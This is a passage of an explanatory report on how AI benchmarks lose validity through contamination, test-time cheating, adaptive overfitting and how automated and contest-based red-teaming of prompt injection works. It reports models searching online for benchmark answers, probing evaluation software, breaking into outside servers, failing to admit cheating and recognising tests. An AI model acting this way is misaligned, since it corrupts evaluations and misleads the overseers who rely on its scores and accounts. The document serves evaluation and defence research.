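A developer can raise a score without using the test's items, for example by training the model on thousands of generated problems similar to them or training it to answer in the format the grader scores highest. Some of this training may teach useful skills. An evaluator can check how far those skills extend by changing the tasks slightly and retesting the model.

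MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo introduced in October 2026, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the programming test DeepSWE and updates the grading to match. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent.

Tuning is a plausible explanation, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Both models' scores fell by similar amounts, as they would if the new versions were harder for everybody. The comparison would be more convincing evidence of tuning if some models kept their scores, or if skilled programmers found both versions equally hard.

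More specific evidence points to contamination. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker studied Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench and found that in 23 per cent of attempts its output included grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, K3.1 still followed the old rule, which training on similar tasks alone would not explain.

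In their replication, Qin and colleagues found apparent hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When they prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges, and K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test used.

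An AI judge counted the matches, and some may not come from exposure to the test set. A model could, for example, guess a standard vocal range from music textbooks. The older model's six matches roughly indicate how often such guesses or judging errors occur, although that model may also have had some exposure. The gap between 34 and 6 is too wide to dismiss as guesses or judging errors.

### How much of a rise is real

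In January 2025, Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of difficult questions from many academic fields. The best model scored 8 per cent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 with tools. The questions had been public for most of that time, so contamination could explain some of the 66-point rise.

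A simple calculation shows how much leakage it would take to explain the rise. Suppose a model has memorised a share ℓ of the questions and gets all of those right, and that these questions are as hard as the rest. If its reported score is s, its score on questions it has not seen is

t = (s − ℓ) / (1 − ℓ).

| Share of questions memorised | Score on the remaining questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
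| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 72% | 8% |

Even if Fable 5.2 had memorised a fifth of the test, it would have answered about two-thirds of the other questions correctly. Contamination could account for the entire rise only if the model had memorised nearly three-quarters of the test. ERNIE's results show that leakage on that scale can happen with old and widely copied tests. But the closest of the benchmarks to Humanity's Last Exam is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. ERNIE reproduced about a third of its items, and the other three base models reproduced none.

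Most of the rise is therefore probably real, although part of it may come from tools and larger token budgets. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, larger token budgets alone added about 12 points on this exam.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, have since released a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68 per cent on it for Claude Opus 5.5. Scores therefore remain high after an effort to improve the questions, although refinement does not solve contamination if the questions were already public. The exam can still separate strong models from weaker ones, but it has much less room to measure future progress than it did in 2025.

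### Finding answers during the test

A model that never saw a test in training can still get the answers while taking it. In August 2026, the US company Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on cybersecurity tasks. The model reached the code-hosting site GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's public files and searched them for solutions (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*).

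Frontier Security ran this test independently, using free software from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Insurance Journal (2026). News reports, however, presented it as an escape from a British government sandbox. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, which draws on Reuters, described the test environment as one the institute had developed. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the software. Frontier said it had not intentionally allowed internet access. Both accounts are consistent with Frontier having unknowingly left GitHub reachable when it configured the software.

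Frontier also argued that the model's behaviour showed it lacked the internal guardrails that other models have. This is doubtful, because models from the leading American companies often cheat too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, attempted it at least some of the time. The models searched online for solutions, attacked systems outside the scope of the task or probed the evaluation software for answers. Cheating did not consistently increase or decrease with capability. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models reportedly broke into Hugging Face's servers in July to take the answers to a test.

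Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models often failed to admit cheating and often left it out of their written reasoning. They described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses an AI monitor and has people read the transcripts, which delays its results. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores, but it cannot be certain. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

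Faulty tasks can provoke this behaviour. A configuration error made one of AISI's hacking tasks impossible, and the model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluators can block GitHub during a hacking test, but models need web access for BrowseComp, which tests their ability to find obscure facts online. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and searched for the test's answers. The questions were hard to answer by ordinary searching, as intended, and their unusual style helped the model identify the test.

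After improving its detection, Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in the results for a team of agents. It blocked the sources of the leaked answers and ran those questions again. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right, so the score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 points. This is direct evidence that giving zero credit for every compromised question can overstate the effect of a leak, at least with a strong model.

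Publishing a behavioural test can make its results less informative even if the test has no answers to leak. Descriptions of the scenario and transcripts from earlier models can enter later training data, which makes later models more likely to recognise the test. For example, a model that recognises a scenario in which it could deceive a fictional employer may behave honestly because it is being tested, so the evaluator learns little about how it would behave in real use.

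Evaluators sometimes count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The count probably misses cases, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A mention also doesn't prove that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. Comparing how the model behaves in a well-known scenario and an unfamiliar one would provide better evidence, if both give it similar incentives to misbehave.

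### Useful life in months

OpenAI was willing to report SWE-bench Verified results for 18 months, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor for less than ten months. Humanity's Last Exam went from very hard to mostly solved in 22 months. A developer planning a difficult public test of software or expert knowledge might expect it to be useful at the frontier for one to two years, although three prominent cases are too few to support a confident forecast. In the earlier cost example, a developer with three releases a year would not break even within 18 months.

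That range would be wrong for many other tests, and contamination of the same test can differ between models. HumanEval is five years old, and its exact items have leaked heavily into two of the four base models but only slightly into the other two. A test also lasts longer if its early scores are low, its tasks do not come from public code and its answers are not online.

How much value a test loses depends just as much on its purpose. NIST (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed TLO, a simulated attack on a company network, in 1 of 10 attempts. Four other models had already completed it, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. TLO is therefore much less useful for finding out which models can complete such an attack at all, but it can still measure how reliably they do it.

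A contaminated test can also still help rule out an ability. If a model has seen the answers to a sound hacking test and still fails most of it after serious elicitation, the leak makes its failure stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. The same test would be nearly useless for deciding whether a high-scoring model is dangerous.

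## Keeping a reusable test valid

Evaluators can extend a test's useful life, but each method addresses only some of the causes of decay. The best-known method is a held-out set, a group of test items that the evaluator keeps private so developers cannot train on them.

### Five kinds of contamination

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify contamination by which remedy fails to remove it. Each type in the table remains after at least the usual remedy for the type above it.

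| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, even if translated or partly reworded | Training data includes a public question set | Keep the items private |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | A private genetics test draws on published case reports | Track sources, and write items that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome the item asks about | A model must "predict" a discovery made before its training ended | Ask about matters still unresolved when training ends |
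| Distributional | Many items with the same pattern | A model knows the template behind a new word problem | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent finds the solution online or in a leftover file | Isolate the test and read the transcripts |

A private held-out set prevents only direct contamination. Suppose evaluators secretly write 500 hacking tasks about publicly documented software flaws. The tasks themselves stay out of the training data, but the model may have been trained on a report about every flaw. That is acceptable if the evaluators are testing whether the model can exploit known flaws, but it is a serious problem if they are testing whether it can find new ones.

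The categories are harder to apply than they look in the table. Two outside coders used them on 29 documents and often disagreed about acquired contamination, mainly about whether it could occur in a given test. In a wider set of 38 documents, only 5 per cent fully reported their controls on direct contamination, and none covered all five types. Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short disclosure form to every score, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. The form belongs with the score because a benchmark's author cannot know whether someone else's test run had internet access.

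### What each remedy costs and how it fails

Keeping a held-out test set private takes little effort, but its owner must then test every model. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, take on this work for a language test covering 30 languages. They keep the items private, publish a few examples that are not in the test, and update a public leaderboard themselves. They have evaluated 53 models so far.

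Authors who want to publish their test items can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to every test file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. This costs almost nothing, but it depends on developers' cooperation and misses copies without the string. Searching for the questions themselves misses reworded copies, which can matter just as much. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's scores to the level of GPT-4.

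OpenAI also recommends password protection. A program that collects web pages for training cannot read the contents of a locked file, but the protection ends when somebody posts an unlocked copy. An agent that finds both the file and the password could also open it during a test.

Replacing items on a schedule limits how long a leak remains useful. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes private tests that are generated from recent research preprints and will become public when they expire. Two people check each test for poor items. Evaluators must keep renewing such tests because later models may have been trained on the preprints. Replacement is expensive, at $30,000 each time in the earlier cost example. It also makes scores from different years harder to compare, as Al-Lawati and colleagues point out. Evaluators can partly correct for this by running several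 older models on both the old and the new items.

A program can generate variants much more cheaply by changing names, numbers or pieces of code. This helps when a model has memorised particular answers or learned a superficial pattern, but not when the leaked knowledge still applies after the change, as it did in Singh's experiment with reworded tasks. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before testing and reporting scores on both the original and the changed items. They also favour publishing the generator so that others can produce fresh items. Developers could then train on an unlimited supply of generated items, which is harmless only if the test is meant to measure the ability to solve everything the generator can produce.

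Fixing a test's faulty items does not remove contamination if the items are already public. Repair is also laborious and can leave many faults in place, as it did with SWE-bench Verified. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, advises anyone who revises a benchmark to explain the changes and compare results on the old and new versions.

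The most expensive remedy is to have experts write tasks privately and grade the answers by hand, as OpenAI does for GDPval, its test of professional work. Writing tasks privately reduces their exposure, and a trained reviewer can accept a correct answer that an automatic test would reject. But reviewers take time and may disagree, and an expert who adapts a published case reintroduces derivative contamination.

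### A test that models can answer but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a contamination-resistant way to publish tests, which is to release a model's internal results from reading the questions instead of the text. As a language model reads a question, each layer computes numbers for every word and stores some of them for later use. The model needs only these stored numbers and one further internal result for the last word to start answering, whereas ordinary training needs the words themselves.

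A test author would therefore run each question through a widely used "anchor model" and publish the resulting numbers with the correct answer, but not the question. If D is the original test, φ(D) its published form and M the model, the method should satisfy

M(φ(D)) ≈ M(D),

so that the model answers about as well as it would from the text. Recovering the text should also be impractical, and evaluators should be able to convert the numbers for use with other models.

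Keeping the text secret seems to be the hardest requirement. In a standard model, the numbers stored in the first layer depend only on each word and its position, so anyone with the anchor model could calculate them for the whole vocabulary and look for matches. A user might also add an instruction to repeat the question. Errors in converting between models could lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. Companies with closed models would also have to let evaluators load internal data that their public services do not normally accept. The proposal is a useful direction for research, but evaluators cannot yet rely on it.

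### Learning about a hidden test from its scores

Developers can learn about private test items without seeing them. Suppose a developer asks an outside evaluator to test its safeguards on 500 private harmful requests. The developer receives the score, adjusts the safeguards and asks for a retest. After enough rounds, the safeguards may work better on those 500 requests than on harmful requests in general, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

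Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far it can go in the worst case. An attacker submits k random lists of answers to n yes-or-no questions and keeps the lists that score at least 50 per cent. Each of these happens to be slightly better than chance on this particular test. The attacker then takes a majority vote on every question, which combines the small advantages. The final score exceeds 50 per cent by an amount that grows roughly as

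√(k / n),

although the attacker knows nothing about the subject. With 500 questions, the expected score is about 57 per cent after 50 submissions and 71 per cent after 500. On new questions it would still be 50 per cent. Simply choosing the best of 500 random lists would give only about 57 per cent, so most of the inflation comes from combining what the scores reveal.

Ordinary data analysis can have a similar effect. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst trying to predict random labels in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The analyst used 10,000 held-out examples to help choose 500 variables, then tested the result on the same examples. The reported accuracy was over 63 per cent, but the true accuracy was 50 per cent.

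Their solution is a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, which compares each result on the held-out data with the result on data the analyst already has. Applied to a benchmark with public and private items of the same kind, it would work as follows:

1. The evaluator calculates the model's score on both sets.
2. If the gap is below a slightly randomised threshold, the developer receives only the public score.
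3. If the gap is larger, the developer receives the private score with random noise added, and the evaluator deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

A developer who is not overfitting therefore learns almost nothing about the private items. In theory, the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with n, provided the budget grows more slowly than n². In the simulation, a threshold of four percentage points prevented the overfitting, but reported scores could be off by about that much.

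### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method for public leaderboards. The organiser chooses a step size, η. If a new error rate is lower than the participant's previous published best by more than η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, the participant sees the old figure again.

Here is an example with a step of two percentage points:

| Submission | Measured error | Needed for an update | Published error |
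|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3% | Any result | 42% |
| 2 | 40.5% | Below 40% | 42% |
| 3 | 38.8% | Below 40% | 38% |
| 4 | 37.1% | Below 36% | 38% |
| 5 | 35.2% | Below 36% | 36% |

The participant cannot tell whether submission 4 was slightly better or much worse than submission 3. This blocks the voting attack, which relies on knowing which random lists did slightly better than chance, but it also hides some real improvements.

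With a suitable step size, the gap between the published figure and the true error of the best submission is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

Extra submissions raise the error bound only slightly, because k appears only inside a logarithm. No method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n). These formulas leave out constant factors, so they are better guides to how error grows than to its actual size. For 500 items, the Ladder's expression rises only from 0.27 to 0.29 as submissions increase from 50 to 500. An error of that size would make a score useless, so the guarantee is little help for small tests.

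The Ladder did much better in experiments than its guarantee requires. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size, requiring an improvement of about one standard error. It showed only a small bias under a voting attack on 4,000 labels. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions, the rankings barely changed.

However, the number of test items the method needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

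An evaluator checking a safety threshold can reveal even less than a leaderboard does. Dwork and colleagues describe a second method, SparseValidate, that gives only yes-or-no answers and limits both the number of checks and the number of failures. The developer in the example would learn whether its safeguards had passed, but not by how much. To fix a failure, the developer would still need details, which the evaluator could supply from a separate set of requests.

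### Less overfitting than the theory allows

Two large studies found that heavy reuse of test sets had done less damage than the worst case allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after almost a decade of intense use. They drew new images from the same sources and followed the original selection process. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

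The models stayed in almost the same order on the new tests, which suggests that overfitting did not cause the drop in accuracy. Each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If developers had increasingly tuned their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Replacing test items on a schedule carries the same risk, because even a careful copy of a test can differ in difficulty by more than ten points.

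Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle shows participants their scores on one part of the test during a contest and uses another part for the final ranking. The two scores generally matched closely, even though one contest received more than 35,000 submissions. When the best entries showed possible overfitting, it was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

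Overfitting did sometimes affect individual competitors. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in which one team semi-automatically tuned its entry to the public scores and fell from first place to eighth in the final ranking.

Part of the explanation is that most developers are not trying to exploit the test. Blum and Hardt note that people who use a score only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are, in effect, following the Ladder. Mania and colleagues (2019) give another reason in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. Models built for ImageNet make very similar predictions, so testing one more of them reveals less about the test set than testing an unrelated model would.

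These findings are less reassuring for tests of AI agents, which often have fewer than 500 tasks. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, and several of the contests with large gaps had very small test sets. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites research in which this kind of overfitting was most common with about 1,000 examples or fewer. A developer that repeatedly adjusts an agent against 89 private tasks should expect somewhat inflated scores even if the tasks never leak.

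### Why leaked questions are a different problem

The participants in those contests learned about the hidden answers only through scores. A model trained on leaked questions gets the answers directly, and a single leaked file provides all of them. The answer key to 500 four-option questions contains up to 1,000 bits of information. A score reported as a whole number from 0 to 500 contains fewer than nine bits, so even a perfectly efficient attacker would need more than 100 scores to reconstruct a 1,000-bit key.

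The Ladder and Thresholdout therefore offer no protection against contamination, and the good record of ImageNet is weak evidence that a public language test will stay valid. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a study that tested models on a private look-alike of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by up to 13 per cent for some model families, including Mistral. As with ImageNet, the new problems could simply have been harder.

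### Whether private tests last longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the best recent study, found no sign that private tests are less saturated than public ones. But only four of its 60 language benchmarks were private, so it could hardly have detected a difference. The study rated 29 of the 60 as highly or very highly saturated, and the researchers advise against relying on secrecy alone.

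Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether secrecy prevents contamination, because models can become capable enough to saturate a test that nobody has leaked. The study supports the narrower point that hiding a test will not keep it difficult.

The same study found less saturation in larger tests, partly because of how it measured saturation. Its index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected statistical error, which shrinks as a test grows. If those models score 80 and 75 per cent, the index is about 0.85 with 500 questions and 0.49 with 10,000. Larger tests distinguish models better, but models may not take any longer to master them. The study also found that tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which is more useful to someone planning a new test.

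Comparing public and private items within one test gives more direct evidence about leakage. *GIM* (2026), which introduced a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, made this comparison for 47 model configurations. Ability estimates from the public and private items had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public items. But because the test was new, many of the models had probably finished training before the public items appeared. Repeating the comparison in a year or two would show much more about how quickly the public items lose their value.

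### The price of secrecy

Outsiders cannot check a private test for mistakes or repeat its results, so they have to trust its owner. A test can also be partly private. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) distinguishes fully public tests, tests that withhold the answers, tests open only to researchers, and closed tests. Publishing questions without answers lets outsiders spot unclear wording, but a developer could pay experts to answer them and train on the result. Giving a few independent reviewers confidential access is safer. An owner can also publish items after retiring them, but outsiders would then find any mistakes long after the scores had been used to make decisions.

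Even a closed test may not stay private for long. When an evaluator tests a model through a company's online service, every question passes through that company's computers, so each company whose model is tested this way has a chance to record the entire set. In agent tests, the company also receives the files and error messages that the agent reads. A company can promise not to store or train on this material, but the evaluator usually cannot verify the promise. With open-weight models, evaluators can avoid the problem by running the tests on their own machines.

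For closed models, an evaluator could randomly divide its private items into two sets, use one routinely and save the other for important decisions. If a company's new model did much better on the routine set than on the reserved one, and other companies' models did not, earlier exposure to the routine items would be a likely explanation. Using the reserved set once would expose it to that company, so the evaluator would need to budget for a replacement.

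## Automated red-teaming and attacks that adapt

Keeping a set of attacks private stops developers from training on it, but the attacks are still fixed, whereas a real attacker tries something else when an approach fails. Human red-teamers adapt in this way, but testing each model takes specialists' time. Developers now give much of the work to other AI models, which can make hundreds of attempts overnight.

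### How the loop works

Much of this research concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a stranger could get its email assistant to send out a private file. The developer prepares 100 scenarios, each with an inbox, an ordinary task from the user and a place for the stranger's text. An attacker model writes a message, and the software puts it in the inbox and runs the assistant, which is the target. A judge, either a program or another AI model, scores what the assistant did, perhaps with partial credit for opening the file without sending it. The attacker model uses the score and the assistant's response to revise the message, then tries again until it succeeds or runs out of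 attempts.

This loop reuses the same software, scenarios and judge for each target, as an evaluation platform does, but writes new messages each time based on the target's last response, as in a red-teaming campaign. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) similarly combines simulated environments, an autonomous attacker and a benchmark in one system.

In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent rewrote the program that produces the attacks instead of just rewording messages. After each five-minute trial, the agent kept its changes only if the score improved. Against GPT-4.1, an agent that could adjust only numerical settings averaged 46 per cent success in the later trials. One that could also add attack templates averaged 64 per cent, and one that could change anything in the program averaged 79 per cent.

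In *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026), a model designed whole attacking systems, tested several on a small sample and built on the best. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI instead trained a dedicated attacker. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks while the models it attacked earned rewards for resisting, so both improved together.

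### What automated attackers cost

Gautam and colleagues ran AutoRISE twice, for a total of $115.85 in model fees over about 15.4 hours.

| Run | Targets | Trials | Cost | Successful attacks | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 3 | 36 | $41.07 | 579 | $0.07 |
| Frontier | GPT-5.4, o4-mini | 150 | $74.78 | 258 | $0.29 |

Judging accounted for more than half the cost of each run, because three models graded every response. The researchers then reduced each run to a set of 200 prompts, and testing another model costs $1 to $3.

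That low price covers only sending finished prompts to another model, which is an ordinary benchmark run. A developer who wants attacks adapted to its own new model has to pay perhaps $75 for another search. That is still only about 0.5% of the $14,800 estimated earlier for Trajectory Labs' campaign, although that campaign had a better-protected target and a harder goal.

A search with AgenticRed costs about $500 to $1,000. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost over $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, but OpenAI has not published the cost.

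The cost of automated red-teaming therefore varies widely, from less than a specialist charges for a day's work to more than most outside evaluators could afford. The expensive searches are the ones aimed at the best-defended models.

### Fixed attacks overstate safety

Several studies have tested the same model or defence with old attacks and then with attacks developed for it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, is an early example. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

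Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used both people and automated methods to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, gave it plenty of computing power and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

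| Target | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 11% | 81% |
| Two defences that add instructions to the prompt (Nasr and colleagues) | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| A model trained to resist prompt injection (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |

The rows can't be compared with each other because the tasks, attackers and numbers of attempts differ. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with more knowledge and computing power than most criminals have. But the gap within each row is so large that a low score against old attacks is very weak evidence of safety.

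Those defences are now old, and developers have since made their models much harder to attack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks collected in a recent public contest succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They wanted to know whether this meant prompt injection was solved.

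One automated attacker consisted of 16 agents working in pairs. The agents could see the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another, and together they had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the attack succeeded in 34 scenarios, 13 of them within the first 150 attempts.

The contrast between 1 and 34 per cent exaggerates the effect of adaptation. Contest entrants had to elicit harmful actions, whereas Kurakin and colleagues tried to elicit harmless but irrelevant ones, such as logging a health reading while booking a tutor, which a model has less reason to refuse. They also counted a scenario as broken if any of hundreds of attempts worked, and switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model.

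A comparison within the study avoids these problems. Three older Gemini Flash models attacked the same target, Gemini 4 Argon, with the same scenarios and limit of 150 attempts, and none succeeded. An evaluator with only those attackers would have reported a perfect score for the target. A loop can therefore go out of date much as a list of attacks does, so evaluators need to replace the attacker model as better ones appear.

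### What carries over to a newer model

Attack prompts quickly become less effective once they are written. The 200 prompts from AutoRISE's Standard run succeeded 58 to 91 per cent of the time on the four models used to develop them, but only 3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On those two models, the Frontier prompts succeeded 8.5 and 12.2 per cent of the time, and eight older public sets succeeded between 0 and 1.4 per cent of the time. A new set is clearly worth having, but like any other benchmark, it becomes less useful over time.

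Some of the apparent decay is due to chance, because a prompt may enter the collection after working only once. When Gautam and colleagues replayed individual prompts on GPT-5.4, only about 29 per cent worked again. A developer that sees an old attack fail should therefore repeat it before concluding that a new safeguard stopped it.

In AgenticRed, Yuan and colleagues developed attack systems on small open-weight models, then used them without further adjustment against newer commercial models. The systems succeeded on 100 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests against GPT-5.1, 88 per cent against GPT-5.2 and 48 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5.

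This is probably because AgenticRed carries over a method of attack rather than a list of finished prompts. It writes new prompts for each target and uses the target's answers to improve them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that injections tuned on small open-weight models did not work on GPT-5, but a search aimed directly at GPT-5 found some that did. The two studies used different tasks, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern holds generally, a developer should expect to use an attacking system on several generations of models, but the attacks it produces may work on only one.

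An attacking system can improve with use. Kurakin and colleagues kept a store of strategies that had worked, and tested its value by having Gemini 4 Argon attack the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. With an empty store, the attack succeeded in 65 per cent of scenarios within 150 attempts. When the attacker could add what it learned from each scenario and use it on the next, success rose to 95 per cent. This learning helps find flaws but complicates comparisons. A model tested later may face an attacker with more stored strategies, so an evaluator who wants to rank models has to freeze the store first.

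The main obstacle to making adaptive attack systems a common standard is that strong attackers are much harder to share than question sets. Researchers often withhold the code or the attacker model because criminals could use them, so outsiders usually cannot run the same attack when a new model appears. Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce only one open-source adaptive attacker, and it broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Their own system broke 6 of the 80 with at most 25 queries each.

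### How contests become benchmarks

Open competitions are another way to collect new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large one that the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. AI judges scored the entries, and people from the institute could review appeals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second contest, held in late 2025, in which an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid it from its user.

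| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attacks kept for the benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 |
| Prize money per attack kept | $37 | $15 |

As with any prize pool, the last row understates the real cost, which also includes model usage and staff.

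The organisers turned the first contest into a benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming) by checking successful attacks with a stricter AI judge and sampling up to five for each combination of model and scenario. They then ran the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attack made a model break the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks, the figure approached 100 per cent for most models.

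The second benchmark shows how quickly such a set becomes outdated. Its attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. By autumn 2026 the rate for the latest Gemini models had fallen below 1 per cent, so the set had been useful for testing Gemini models for about a year.

The organisers' choice of attacks probably shortened the benchmark's useful life. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break. Those 44 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on every other model, whereas none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A smaller benchmark made mainly from attacks on the strongest models might have stayed informative for longer, though it would also have covered fewer scenarios.

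Dziemian and colleagues keep most of the attack texts private, but they give each participating company those aimed at its own models and those aimed at open-weight models. This helps companies fix the flaws, but it also means a company may have trained on part of the benchmark before its next test. Such training could partly explain the fall to below 1 per cent.

The organisers have responded by continuing to hold contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* supports this approach because contestants can tailor their attacks to current models and defences, as real attackers would.

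Gray Swan has a commercial interest in arguing that fixed tests expire and need regular replacement. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers an automated attacker trained on strategies from its contests, private red-teaming by leading contestants, and testing on both benchmarks. However, evidence from CAISI and Google DeepMind also supports this argument, and neither organization depends on selling that service.

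### Petri and Bloom

Two open-source tools from Anthropic use a similar loop to test whether a model flatters its user or quietly works against instructions. These behaviors are harder for a judge to identify than an agent sending a file, which is easy to check.

With Petri, released in October 2025, an evaluator describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the results of any tools the target model calls, and steers the conversation towards worrying behaviour. It can go back to an earlier point and try another direction. A judge model scores the transcript on a list of qualities such as deception. Anthropic's first trial used 111 descriptions on 14 models.

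Bloom, which followed in December 2025, starts from one behaviour and measures how often it occurs. It identifies what the behaviour would look like, generates scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and scores the transcripts. Because it writes new scenarios for each run, there is no fixed question set to leak. Evaluators who want comparable results have to use the same settings and starting examples, and even then their scenarios will differ.

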